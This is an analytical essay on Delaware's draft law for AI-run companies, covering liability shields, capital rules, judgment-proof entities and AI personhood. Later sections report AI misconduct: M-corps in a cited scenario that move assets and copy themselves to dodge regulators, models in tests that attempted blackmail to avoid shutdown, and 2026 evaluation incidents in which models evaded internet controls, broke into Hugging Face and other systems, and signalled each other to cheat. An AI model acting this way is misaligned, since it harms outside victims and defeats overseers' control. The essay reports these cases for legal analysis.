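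The draft defines "willful" broadly, covering anyone who "knew or should have known" that the conduct was of a kind the law prohibits. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) describes this exception as covering a "deliberate crime", which is narrower than the draft. The supplier would still struggle to use the exception, because the member must have "used the AIC to engage in" the violation, and the wholesaler would answer that it used the AIC to buy stock. The supplier could reply that the agent broke in to do that job. Unless courts read "used" broadly, the exception will cover owners who set out to break the law but not those whose software did so unasked.

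The exception for the stated purpose could matter more in the dispute over the €400,000 contract. Outsiders count as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings. If the wholesaler's filing described the business as placing orders of up to €50,000, the seller could hardly claim ignorance, and the AIC could argue that it had no power to make the deal. The filing would work much like Ulpian's notice in front of the shop, except that it would count even against people who had never seen it. But a narrow purpose is risky for the member, because a member that ignores signs of larger orders loses the shield. Most members will probably prefer a vague purpose, although the draft asks for a "reasonably detailed" description.

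For wrongs like the break-in, the shield takes less from victims than it first appears to, because it mainly prevents courts from holding a careful company vicariously liable for its AI agent, which no court has yet done. It changes much more for contracts, because the seller could normally claim only against the AIC and not against everything the wholesaler owns.

The wholesaler could get a similar result today by putting its agent in an ordinary LLC set up by a human. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the current rules, Government Technology reports. But Delaware requires no minimum capital for an LLC, so the AIC's capital rules are a real gain for creditors, and any fair criticism of the shield must account for them.

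### The five-part test of capital

An AIC is adequately capitalised if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities, including contingent liabilities, plus the minimum capital amount.
- Its cash, or investments that are nearly as good as cash, at least equal the minimum capital amount.

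A contingent liability is a debt that may or may not arise, such as damages in an undecided lawsuit. The draft leaves the amount of minimum capital to the Secretary of State.

Suppose the wholesaler is a Delaware company, the losses are the same as before but in dollars, and the minimum is $100,000. The wholesaler puts $500,000 in cash into an AIC that has no debts. Before any losses occur, the AIC meets the fourth condition because its $500,000 is more than its debts plus the $100,000 minimum.

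The agent then signs the contract at eight times the usual price, so the AIC owes $400,000 for stock worth $50,000. Its assets are now $550,000 and its liabilities plus the minimum are $500,000, so it still passes by $50,000. If the minimum were $200,000, it would fail, and the shield against agency law would be gone before anybody at the wholesaler had seen the order. If the agent then broke into the supplier's server an hour later, the shield would no longer apply. The supplier's rights could therefore depend on which mistake the agent made first.

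The supplier could also challenge the second condition by arguing that $500,000 is never "sufficient capital" for an agent that roams the internet and can damage any server it finds. This argument is stronger than the injured man's in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, where the taxi companies carried all the insurance that the law required. A Delaware judge would have to decide how much capital is sufficient, and the draft provides no method for doing so.

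Even if the AIC failed the test, the supplier would not automatically win against the member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member has a shield "except where it fails to capitalize the company". Under the June text, however, the supplier of an inadequately capitalized AIC still has to persuade a court to accept an argument from agency law, which section 81-303(c) would no longer block. The next subsection begins "Even if the AIC is adequately capitalized, the member is liable if", which could imply that a member with an underfunded AIC is always liable. Clearer wording could prevent long litigation over whether that is so.

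### Does the duty to top up undo the shield?

Section 81-402 requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes this money to the AIC, and a creditor of the AIC may enforce the obligation.

If we set the contract aside, the supplier has a $2 million claim from the break-in. The AIC's liabilities plus the minimum are now $2.1 million, against assets of $500,000. To make the AIC adequately capitalised again, the member would have to add slightly more than $1.6 million. The AIC could then pay the supplier in full and have about $100,000 left. On this reading, the shield protects the member from paying the supplier directly, but the member still has to provide the money through the AIC.

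While the claim is in dispute, the required sum could be smaller. When American courts assess whether a company is insolvent, they usually multiply a contingent liability by the chance that it will fall due. If the supplier had a 30% chance of winning, its claim would count as $600,000 and the top-up would be about $200,000. If the supplier won a judgment, the full amount would count.

The member has good arguments against this reading. Under the general rule in section 81-303(a), members are not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". The shield against agency law also depends on the AIC's capital at the time of the act, which would have little purpose if the member always had to make up the difference afterwards. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the sandbox is the chance to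 test an autonomous entity "with a liability shield".

The text more plainly supports the supplier. The word "keep" describes a continuing duty, and the definition of adequate capital expressly counts contingent liabilities and has no exception for damages. The drafters also gave creditors the power to enforce the duty, and that power would be of little use if the duty ended whenever a creditor had a large claim.

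| What the court decides about the $2 million claim | Member pays beyond its $500,000 | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds and no top-up is due | Nothing | Up to $500,000 |
| The top-up duty covers the whole claim | About $1.6 million | $2 million |
| Capital was inadequate and agency law makes the member liable | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| The member was itself careless | $1.5 million | $2 million |

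The last three results assume the member can pay. If the member is an LLC that owns little except the AIC, a duty to contribute $1.6 million is worth little. Applicants must prove they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft defines the term only for AICs and does not clearly require applicants to remain adequately capitalised.

A member might also try to leave by dissolving the AIC, which it can do at any time. The member is then liable for many claims only up to the value of any assets it took out of the AIC after dissolution. The draft leaves open whether the member must still pay a top-up that was already due. A wholesaler that learned of the break-in on Monday might dissolve the AIC on Tuesday and argue that this ended its duty to keep the AIC funded.

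A further provision could make the payment circular. The AIC must reimburse its member for amounts it incurs in lawsuits because of its membership, with exceptions for disloyalty, carelessness towards the AIC and improper withdrawals. If the supplier sued to enforce the top-up and won, the member could then ask the AIC to return the money. A court would surely resist this, perhaps by treating the failure to contribute as a breach of the member's duty of care, but the drafters should resolve the issue themselves.

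The choice between these readings is the most important decision in the bill. A full duty to top up would make the AIC better for victims than an A-corp with limited liability, although few companies might then want one. Without that duty, an AIC is a limited liability company with a cash reserve. The reserve may still be useful, but only the Secretary of State would decide its size.

### Who is behind the proposal

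In July 2025 the state legislature passed a joint resolution on an AI sandbox, which "requires actual legislation to become reality" (Delaware News, 2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission then formed a subcommittee to work on rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to its annual report (2025). The commission lists Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, among the subcommittee's members. Under the draft, that court alone would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions.

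John Nay, who co-wrote the July 2026 *Fortune* article announcing the plan, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software. He also wrote *The Phantom Agent* with Gervais. The *Fortune* article describes the framework for working with industry as a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai". The article's other author, Patibanda-Sanchez, would run the sandbox. The Next Web pointed out that the people promoting the scheme would also operate it or had helped design it. Companies that must record every action of an AI agent and report to a regulator are also natural customers for compliance software. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but neither Nay nor Patibanda-Sanchez is a neutral judge of whether the shield is too generous.

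Their main argument is that autonomous commerce will happen anyway, and will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure unless the United States gives it an accountable legal structure. AI agents already run businesses. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. But the shop opened without a new kind of legal entity, which counts against the need for one. People who want anonymity are also unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The sandbox would attract companies that courts can already reach and that want less liability.

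Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, argued instead at a June meeting that AI agents are already making transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. His point about accountability is fair for harm to strangers, such as the supplier, but much less so for contracts, which usually bind whoever uses the agent.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. If an AIC became insolvent, any unpaid fees would be the first debt repaid, before those owed to the supplier and the customer. A small trial would raise almost nothing, so the revenue depends on AICs becoming permanent, which she has said she wants if the tests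 go well.

### Confidential records and an inquiry from Congress

The public would see little of what happens in the sandbox, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it as a way to test agentic commerce "in daylight". Records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. Officials could share them with other regulators, and a victim who sued could ask a court to order the AIC to produce its own records. But a business checking whether an AIC had caused trouble before could not get its incident reports by asking the state.

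The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one within six months of the last test. The act expires 36 months after enactment, but the sandbox may start six months after enactment and run for 30 months, so the final report could be due as late as month 42, after the law has lapsed. Legislators might have to decide whether to keep AICs before they have read the final report.

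On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the shield looked too generous and was not justified well enough. His second criticism is stronger. The shield might turn out to be modest, depending on how courts read the duty to top up, but its supporters have not explained why a careful owner needs more protection than an ordinary LLC provides.

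Quinn reports that the bill was still a draft as of 19 November. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, has said that the legislature will not consider it before 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho acted first, with a 2022 statute under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Under Utah's 2024 law, public bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. The ban also covers bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

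Legislators were reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature, which had reached Utah's Great Salt Lake, and these lists suggest that AI was not their main worry. Someone who can sue on behalf of a lake can obstruct farms and mines. Legislators seem to have added AI as another nonhuman thing that somebody might one day want to represent in court.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. It would also make the owners and users of an AI system responsible for harm it causes. The ban on managing companies would rule out an AIC under Ohio law, whatever its name.

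The Idaho and Utah laws probably would not stop those states from recognising a Delaware AIC, because an AIC is a company and both states recognise companies as persons. If an AIC damaged a server in Idaho, a court there could treat it like any other out-of-state company without granting personhood to the software. The clause that counts an AI manager as a "person" only governs how to read the act, though the wholesaler's opponents might cite it. States also generally apply the law of a company's home state when they decide whether its owner must pay its debts, so Delaware's liability shield could protect the AIC's owner from the Idaho supplier's claim despite Idaho's ban.

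Denying AI personhood is also different from barring the defence that "the AI did it". Utah has done both. Under another 2024 Utah statute, "it is not a defense" to a breach of certain consumer protection laws that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. California's AB 316 bars a similar defence in civil cases but does not mention personhood.

The two kinds of law block different defenses. If the wholesaler argues that its agent is a separate person responsible for its own actions, as the tribunal understood Air Canada to argue about its chatbot, a ban on personhood defeats that argument. If the wholesaler admits that the agent is a thing but argues that it acted by itself, the ban is irrelevant and the supplier needs a rule like California's. Neither rule makes a careful wholesaler liable.

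Neither rule prevents a liability shield. A wholesaler in Boise could form an ordinary LLC, give it $10,000 and a subscription to an AI purchasing agent, and have the agent buy inventory on the LLC's behalf. The agent would still not be a legal person, as Idaho requires, and an unpaid supplier could normally recover no more than the LLC had.

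## Could an AI legal person pay for harm, and would liability change its behaviour?

An AI legal person could pay for harm only out of its own assets and any insurance it had. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay an award "judgment-proof".

A judgment-proof defendant cannot fully compensate its victim. Liability also prevents less harm, because an owner who can lose only a small sum has little reason to spend much on precautions. The problem long predates AI, but it gets worse when anyone can set up thousands of small entities that all run on the same model. Even if the agent itself would avoid harm to protect its assets, as some supporters of AI personhood argue, it would still take too little care if it had few assets.

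### The judgment-proof problem

The standard analysis comes from the economist Steven Shavell. As Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out, someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 exactly like one that costs them $30,000, since either would take everything. In the simplest version of his model, the person is strictly liable and cares only about average costs. They choose the amount of care, x, that minimises

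x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, H is the harm an accident would do, and A is the person's assets. The term min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. For society, the best level of care minimises x + p(x) × H, which includes all of the harm.

Suppose the wholesaler puts its purchasing agent in a separate entity with a liability shield, so A is whatever the entity owns. Each year the agent has a 5% chance of causing €2 million of damage to somebody's server. Precautions costing €40,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%.

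If the entity can pay in full, the precautions reduce its expected damages from €100,000 to €20,000. The wholesaler takes them because they cost €40,000 and save €80,000. If the entity has only €500,000, expected damages fall from €25,000 to €5,000, and the wholesaler has no financial reason to spend €40,000 to save €20,000. The precautions are worth their cost only if the entity has more than €1 million in assets, because only then does 4% of its assets exceed €40,000.

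The owner therefore has reason to be careful even if the entity holds less than the full €2 million. The threshold also depends on the precaution. An equally effective one costing €10,000 would be worth buying for any entity with more than €250,000. Owners of entities with little money may therefore still take cheap measures, such as capping a payment account, but probably won't take expensive ones, such as months of testing.

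Negligence works slightly better than strict liability here, because a careful defendant owes nothing. With €900,000 in the entity, the precautions would save the wholesaler €36,000 under strict liability, which is less than they cost. Under negligence they would save it all €45,000 of expected damages, so it would buy them. The supplier would be safer, but it would get nothing if the careful agent broke its server anyway.

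Judgment-proof parties also do too many risky things. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The wholesaler with €500,000 in its entity would run an agent that earned €30,000 a year because its own expected bill is only €25,000, even though the expected harm to others is €100,000. In a later version of the analysis, Shavell (2005) notes that his model is about individuals but that many of its conclusions should also hold for firms.

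### Minimum capital, insurance and liable owners

A legislature could require every AI entity to hold a minimum amount of capital. A minimum of €1.2 million would make the precautions worthwhile in this example, although the supplier would still be €800,000 short after a break-in. Choosing the figure well would require knowing roughly how likely and how large the harm is. Delaware's draft leaves the amount to the Secretary of State, who would have little data on either.

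A minimum capital requirement also excludes some people who should be allowed to take part. A small firm might easily afford €60,000 a year, enough to cover precautions and the remaining expected harm, but not have €1.2 million to set aside.

Insurance avoids that difficulty, but it has to be compulsory because judgment-proof parties rarely want it. If an entity with €500,000 in assets bought €2 million of cover, three-quarters of the premium would pay for losses that the entity would never have borne.

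The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can check the precautions. If it can, it will charge a careless entity about €100,000 a year and a careful one about €20,000, so the wholesaler will buy the precautions. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the wholesaler saves €40,000 by not buying them. In that case, an owner with €1.5 million at stake would be careful without insurance but careless with it. For this reason, Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that minimum capital may work better where insurers can't observe care.

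Insurers of AI agents could probably see some precautions and not others. Shavell's 1986 paper contrasts safety equipment, which an insurer can inspect, with how well a power company trains its operators, which the insurer can't easily judge. Similarly, an insurer could probably check an agent's spending cap or list of approved websites, but would find it harder to judge whether anyone had properly tested a recent update to the model.

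A third remedy is to make someone else liable too, for example by piercing the corporate veil. This reduces the risk to the extent that the other party has money to lose and can control the entity. The wholesaler has some control because it sets the agent's permissions.

The table compares these remedies under strict liability, for an entity that starts with €500,000:

| Rule | Does the owner buy the €40,000 precautions? | How much can the supplier collect? |
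|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | No | €500,000 |
| Minimum capital of €1.2 million | Yes | €1.2 million |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can check care | Yes | €2 million |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check care | No | €2 million |
| Owner with ample assets is also liable | Yes | €2 million |
| Public fund pays whatever the entity cannot | No | €2 million |

Safety regulation could require the precautions if the regulator knew which ones worked. But an owner who followed the rules would still not pay for the remaining harm, so too many agents would do risky work.

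### Ten agents in ten companies

These remedies assume a fixed number of entities. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI undermines this assumption, in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and put very little money in each.

Suppose the wholesaler has €2 million and ten purchasing agents, each with the same risk as before. If one company holds all ten, a victim of any agent can claim against the full €2 million. Precautions then save at least €50,000 per agent, even allowing for the chance that several agents cause accidents in the same year, so the wholesaler will pay the €40,000 they cost for each agent. If it instead puts each agent in its own company with €200,000, the total capital is the same, but each victim can claim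 against only a tenth of it. Precautions then save only €8,000 per agent, so the wholesaler buys none.

A rule requiring €200,000 per company would not help, because all ten companies already comply with it. Requiring each company to hold a few agents would not help much either. With two agents and €400,000 in each company, the precautions still save no more than €16,000 per agent. Zucca similarly finds that entities made up of a few units keep most of the liability shield.

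He proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control. The victim could then claim against the wholesaler's whole €2 million, however many companies it had formed. The rule would also have helped the man injured by a taxi in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, where the defendant had split a fleet among ten companies. The rule depends on finding out who controls each entity, which is much easier if the law requires a public register of owners.

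### One defect and a thousand accidents

Insurance has a different weakness, because it works best when accidents happen independently of each other, as most car crashes do. If 1,000 purchasing agents each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a €2 million loss, the insurer could expect about ten claims a year, or €20 million. There would be more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a €40 million reserve would nearly always be enough.

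But many AI entities run on the same model. If the danger is a single defect in that model, there might be a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 agents break into servers. The average cost is still €20 million a year, but in a year when the break-ins happen, claims total €2 billion and the €40 million reserve covers only 2% of each victim's loss. An insurer can't solve this by signing up more customers who use the same model.

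Capital rules for insurers may not help either. A common standard requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability, or all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure with a 1 in 250 chance of happening in a year falls outside this standard, so the insurer needs no capital for it. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 would avoid €6 million of expected harm a year but would not change the required capital. Zucca therefore thinks regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep firms solvent.

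If the defect is in the model, the developer is the company that can prevent it. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells the risk to investors. The victims of AI entities are in the investors' position, except that they never agreed to take the risk and can't charge for it. Rules for this kind of sale, called securitisation, often require the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk so that it has a reason to lend carefully.

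A developer that bore only 5% of the €2 billion loss would have far too little reason to prevent it. If better testing cut the annual chance of the shared failure from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent €10 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only €500,000. On Zucca's analysis, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. If nobody outside the company can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm, presumably because customers can't pay extra for safety they can't see.

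Zucca claims that developers pay for only a small fraction of the harm under current law. This is less true when the people harmed are individuals in the EU, because they can use the new Product Liability Directive and businesses like the supplier can't. The developer might also be unable to pay €2 billion, so Zucca would require it to hold capital to cover such claims.

### Defendants that nobody could reach

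Besides the question of money, claimants could struggle to enforce their rights against an AI legal person. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this objection in 2017 to the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons. Unlike the signatories of the 2018 open letter, they were mainly concerned with what had happened to people who dealt with other new kinds of legal person.

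One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal personality. It ran up large debts while trying to influence the price of tin, and when the price collapsed in 1985 it could not pay them. The creditors tried to recover the money from the member states. The House of Lords found no rule in English or international law that made the members pay, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council.

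The creditors suffered partly because the Council was an unusual entity. Judges rarely pierce the veil even of ordinary companies, and they had no precedents for doing so with an entity like the Council. Bryson and her co-authors expect the same difficulty with electronic persons. They also warn of defendants that have money but that claimants have no reliable way to sue, as is still the case with the United Nations.

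Looking behind an entity also requires that there be someone behind it. The members of the Tin Council were identifiable states, whereas a robot might operate for years without anyone directing it. The law could require its creators to fund an account at the start, but the robot could spend the money. For some wrongs, a court can imprison a human debtor who owns nothing, but it has no equivalent penalty for a robot with an empty account. The three authors call the electronic person a potential "legal black hole" that absorbs a human's responsibility.

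These objections apply more to badly drafted laws than to every possible law, and Bryson and her co-authors accept that very careful planning might solve some of the problems. One sentence in the Tin Council's founding treaty or in a British statute making the members liable for its debts could have protected the creditors. But the Parliament's option (f) included no such provision, and even Delaware's far more detailed draft leaves it unclear whether the owner must restore the company's funds after a large loss.

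### Machine corporations

A more recent objection starts from companies that already exist. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both AI personhood and companies run only by AI systems, which they call "machine corporations" or M-corps. Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Interest in such companies extends beyond Delaware. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

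In the main scenario of *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations run through software, and do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them.

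Shavell's model treats assets as fixed, but in this scenario the group can reduce them after the harm. Courts in most countries can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors. But the supplier would have to trace the money and then find a court with power over whoever received it, and software could move the money again in the meantime.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that an M-corp can break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose breaking into a server brings in €100,000 and regulators catch one offender in ten. A €2 million fine should deter this, because the expected fine is €200,000. But if the M-corp has only €500,000, it can pay no more than that, so the expected fine is €50,000 and the break-in is profitable.

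The managers of an ordinary company can make the same calculation, but they also have to consider that one of them might go to prison. Shavell had suggested criminal penalties because they can deter people who have too little money to lose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that company law relies on consequences for the humans in control, and that "you cannot put an AI system in jail".

A government can dissolve a company, however, which it can't do to a human being. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), this discretionary power already solves the problem of switching off an AI-run corporation. Dissolution does remove that company, but it is a weak punishment if a replacement costs only a registration fee and can run on the same software the next day, unless the government also bars the people behind the company from starting another.

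Another legal argument is that an M-corp's intentions would be hard to prove. To convict a company, prosecutors often have to show what its employees intended. As Markovic explains, the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read. This is a serious obstacle in criminal cases, but a smaller one when a victim seeks compensation. Delaware's draft would presume that an AI manager intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and a strict liability rule would make intention irrelevant.

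Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people can't read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. They also suggest that international standards against money laundering could keep M-corps from using banks. This might be their most effective proposal against the Marshall Islands scenario, because a company that can't receive payments has little reason to exist. They haven't settled how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

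### Ordinary companies have the same weakness

A defender of AI personhood can answer that the same is true of companies, which every legal system keeps. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware set no minimum capital for companies and that Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 minimum. Large firms have long been able to leave hazardous work to small suppliers with few assets. Arbel and colleagues add that limited liability subsidises entrepreneurship, and that people generally think it benefits society.

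This is a good answer to the claim that the judgment-proof problem alone rules out AI legal persons, but the problem could still be larger with AI entities than with ordinary companies. An ordinary company needs people to do its work, so someone who splits a business into 1,000 companies has to staff them all or share staff among them. Those people can also refuse to do something dangerous, and they can be witnesses afterwards. AI entities remove most of these limits.

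The argument about prison also needs qualifying. Prosecutors can charge the owner of an AI-run company who orders a break-in, and nobody goes to prison when a human buyer causes an accident without being at fault. The difference between an AI manager and a human one matters most when the AI chooses to break the law without anyone asking it to, because a human manager who made that choice could face charges.

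Companies already use whatever arguments they can when their AI systems do harm, and making those systems legal persons would give them another. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by arguing that the claims would restrain protected speech and that it offers ChatGPT "as is". Elon Musk's xAI told a court that the outputs of its chatbot Grok are protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name.

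### Would an AI agent respond to a fine?

Arbel and colleagues base the algorithmic corporation on the expectation that a competent AI agent will avoid harm if it would lose assets it needs. Two of them, Salib and Goldstein, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that basic private-law rights have to come before other regulation of AI systems. Shavell's formula gives some support to this order, because liability does not deter an agent whose assets (A) are zero.

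No legal system has made an AI agent a legal person, so no court has ever fined one, and evidence of how liability would affect one has to come from experiments. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which models, under some conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The tests suggest that the threat of a loss can change a model's behaviour, but these models tried to stop the person who was about to shut them down rather than behave better. An agent that responded to a fine in the same way might hide its assets before the court could take them, much as the M-corps do in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario.

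A better test would give the same purchasing agent the same task thousands of times and vary only the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. If break-ins became rarer as the expected fine rose, the agent would be responding to the money. But if telling the agent that break-ins are illegal made them just as rare, it would be following a rule, and would do so even if it owned nothing.

Timing is another difficulty. The purchasing agent may buy the stock in an afternoon, while the supplier's lawsuit may take two years. By then the copy that entered the server has finished its task and the developer has probably replaced the model. Unlike people, most AI models don't learn from what happens to them in use unless somebody retrains them or stores a record for them to read. The prospect of a fine can therefore influence the agent if it knows about the fine and has goals that extend beyond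 the afternoon, but punishing it afterwards may not change any agent's behaviour.

Liability would more plausibly deter an AI system that manages an algorithmic corporation, and might run the business for years, than one that only places orders. But the managing system would also have more reason to resist a court.

Even an agent that responded perfectly to liability would not solve the judgment-proof problem. An AI manager that cared only about money would do Shavell's calculation more accurately than most people. With €500,000 in the company, it would decline to spend €40,000 on precautions that save the company €20,000. If a break-in were worth more than the expected fine, it would break in. An agent trained to obey the law, as O'Keefe and his co-authors propose, would not make this calculation, so it might be safer with no assets than the first agent would be with €500,000.

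### Who can retrain the model?

Deterrence could still work indirectly, if making the entity pay led a human to improve the agent. Suppose the supplier wins and the court awards it the whole €150,000 that the wholesaler put into the agent's company. The wholesaler loses its investment, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer has lost at most one customer.

The wholesaler might pay the developer more for a safer model, but one that cuts the annual risk of a €2 million loss from 5% to 1% is worth only €6,000 a year to an owner who can lose no more than €150,000. If 1,000 companies in the same position use the model, the developer could charge them at most €6 million more a year for a version that prevents €80 million a year of expected harm. The developer won't retrain the model if that costs €20 million a year.

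Contracts could pass more of the cost to the developer, but the wholesaler has little reason to insist on this while its own loss is so small. A direct legal rule is simpler. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) rejects criminal responsibility for AI agents as impractical. It suggests that developers should have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, and that deployers should be strictly liable when their agents do not.

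If the developer had to pay whatever the 1,000 entities could not, retraining would save it about €74 million a year in expected damages. The developer would then have good reason to spend the €20 million, whether or not the agents respond to fines.

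## Who answers when the responsible human cannot be found?

A rule that makes an owner or developer pay what an AI entity can't afford works only if the victim can find them. The owner may be unknown, dead, or a company that no longer exists. An agent may also escape the control of a known owner. When several companies each supply part of an agent, the victim may be able to identify all of them but not show that any of them did something wrong.

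None of the three legal categories works well in these cases, because even a limited legal person needs assets and someone to carry out a court's orders.

### Known owners, lost control

The best-documented escapes happened in 2026, while two companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI concluded that they were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and at least one noted in its reasoning that this was arguably unauthorised.

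Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model entered an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left them connected. One of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. In a later review, Anthropic counted four incidents, which the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate.

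The owners of these models were known, so the cases concern control rather than identification. A company that loses control of its agent can still be sued if the law keeps it responsible. Roman law did not always keep owners responsible for escaped animals. According to Ulpian, someone hurt by an escaped bear could not sue its former owner, whose ownership ended when the bear got away. Under England's Animals Act 1971, by contrast, an animal's last keeper remains its keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent owners from avoiding liability by losing or abandoning an agent.

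California is already trying to hold OpenAI responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack" and "entirely foreseeable", because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state argues OpenAI is a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state's argument doesn't depend on the agents' legal status. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

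The European Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. Formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc also reports the counterargument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

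Even in these cases, the victims might never have learned who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and by OpenAI's account the intrusion was not connected with OpenAI's models until 20 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. They know whom to hold responsible only because Anthropic kept records, searched them and came forward.

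### Dead, dissolved and unknown owners

An agent usually still has a legal owner after the person who set it up is gone. When someone dies, their property passes to their estate. When an English company is dissolved, its remaining property passes to the Crown, and a creditor can usually ask a court to restore the company to the register within six years. In practice, though, the new owner may be an heir who has never heard of the agent, or a government office that disclaims it. The estate may also have paid out all its money before the agent did any harm.

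If the owner is unknown, a claimant can sometimes pursue the assets first. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid a bitcoin ransom to hackers who had locked a client's computers. Investigators traced most of the bitcoin to an account at an exchange, and the English High Court froze it even though nobody knew who the hackers were. English courts can also order an innocent company that became involved in a wrong to reveal who committed it. The supplier with the damaged server could seek such an order against the cloud company that hosted the purchasing agent. The order would help only if the cloud company knew its customer's real name and was within the court's jurisdiction.

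These remedies are expensive, and they fail if the agent holds no assets and its host keeps no records.

### A default legal status

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and three co-authors, imagines an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then does some harm. The paper argues that requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian would not solve this problem, because owners can die and guardians can disappear. It compares the agent to an orphan, whose obligations society still has to deal with. It therefore proposes that the law define a default status for such agents, so that a court has something to sanction.

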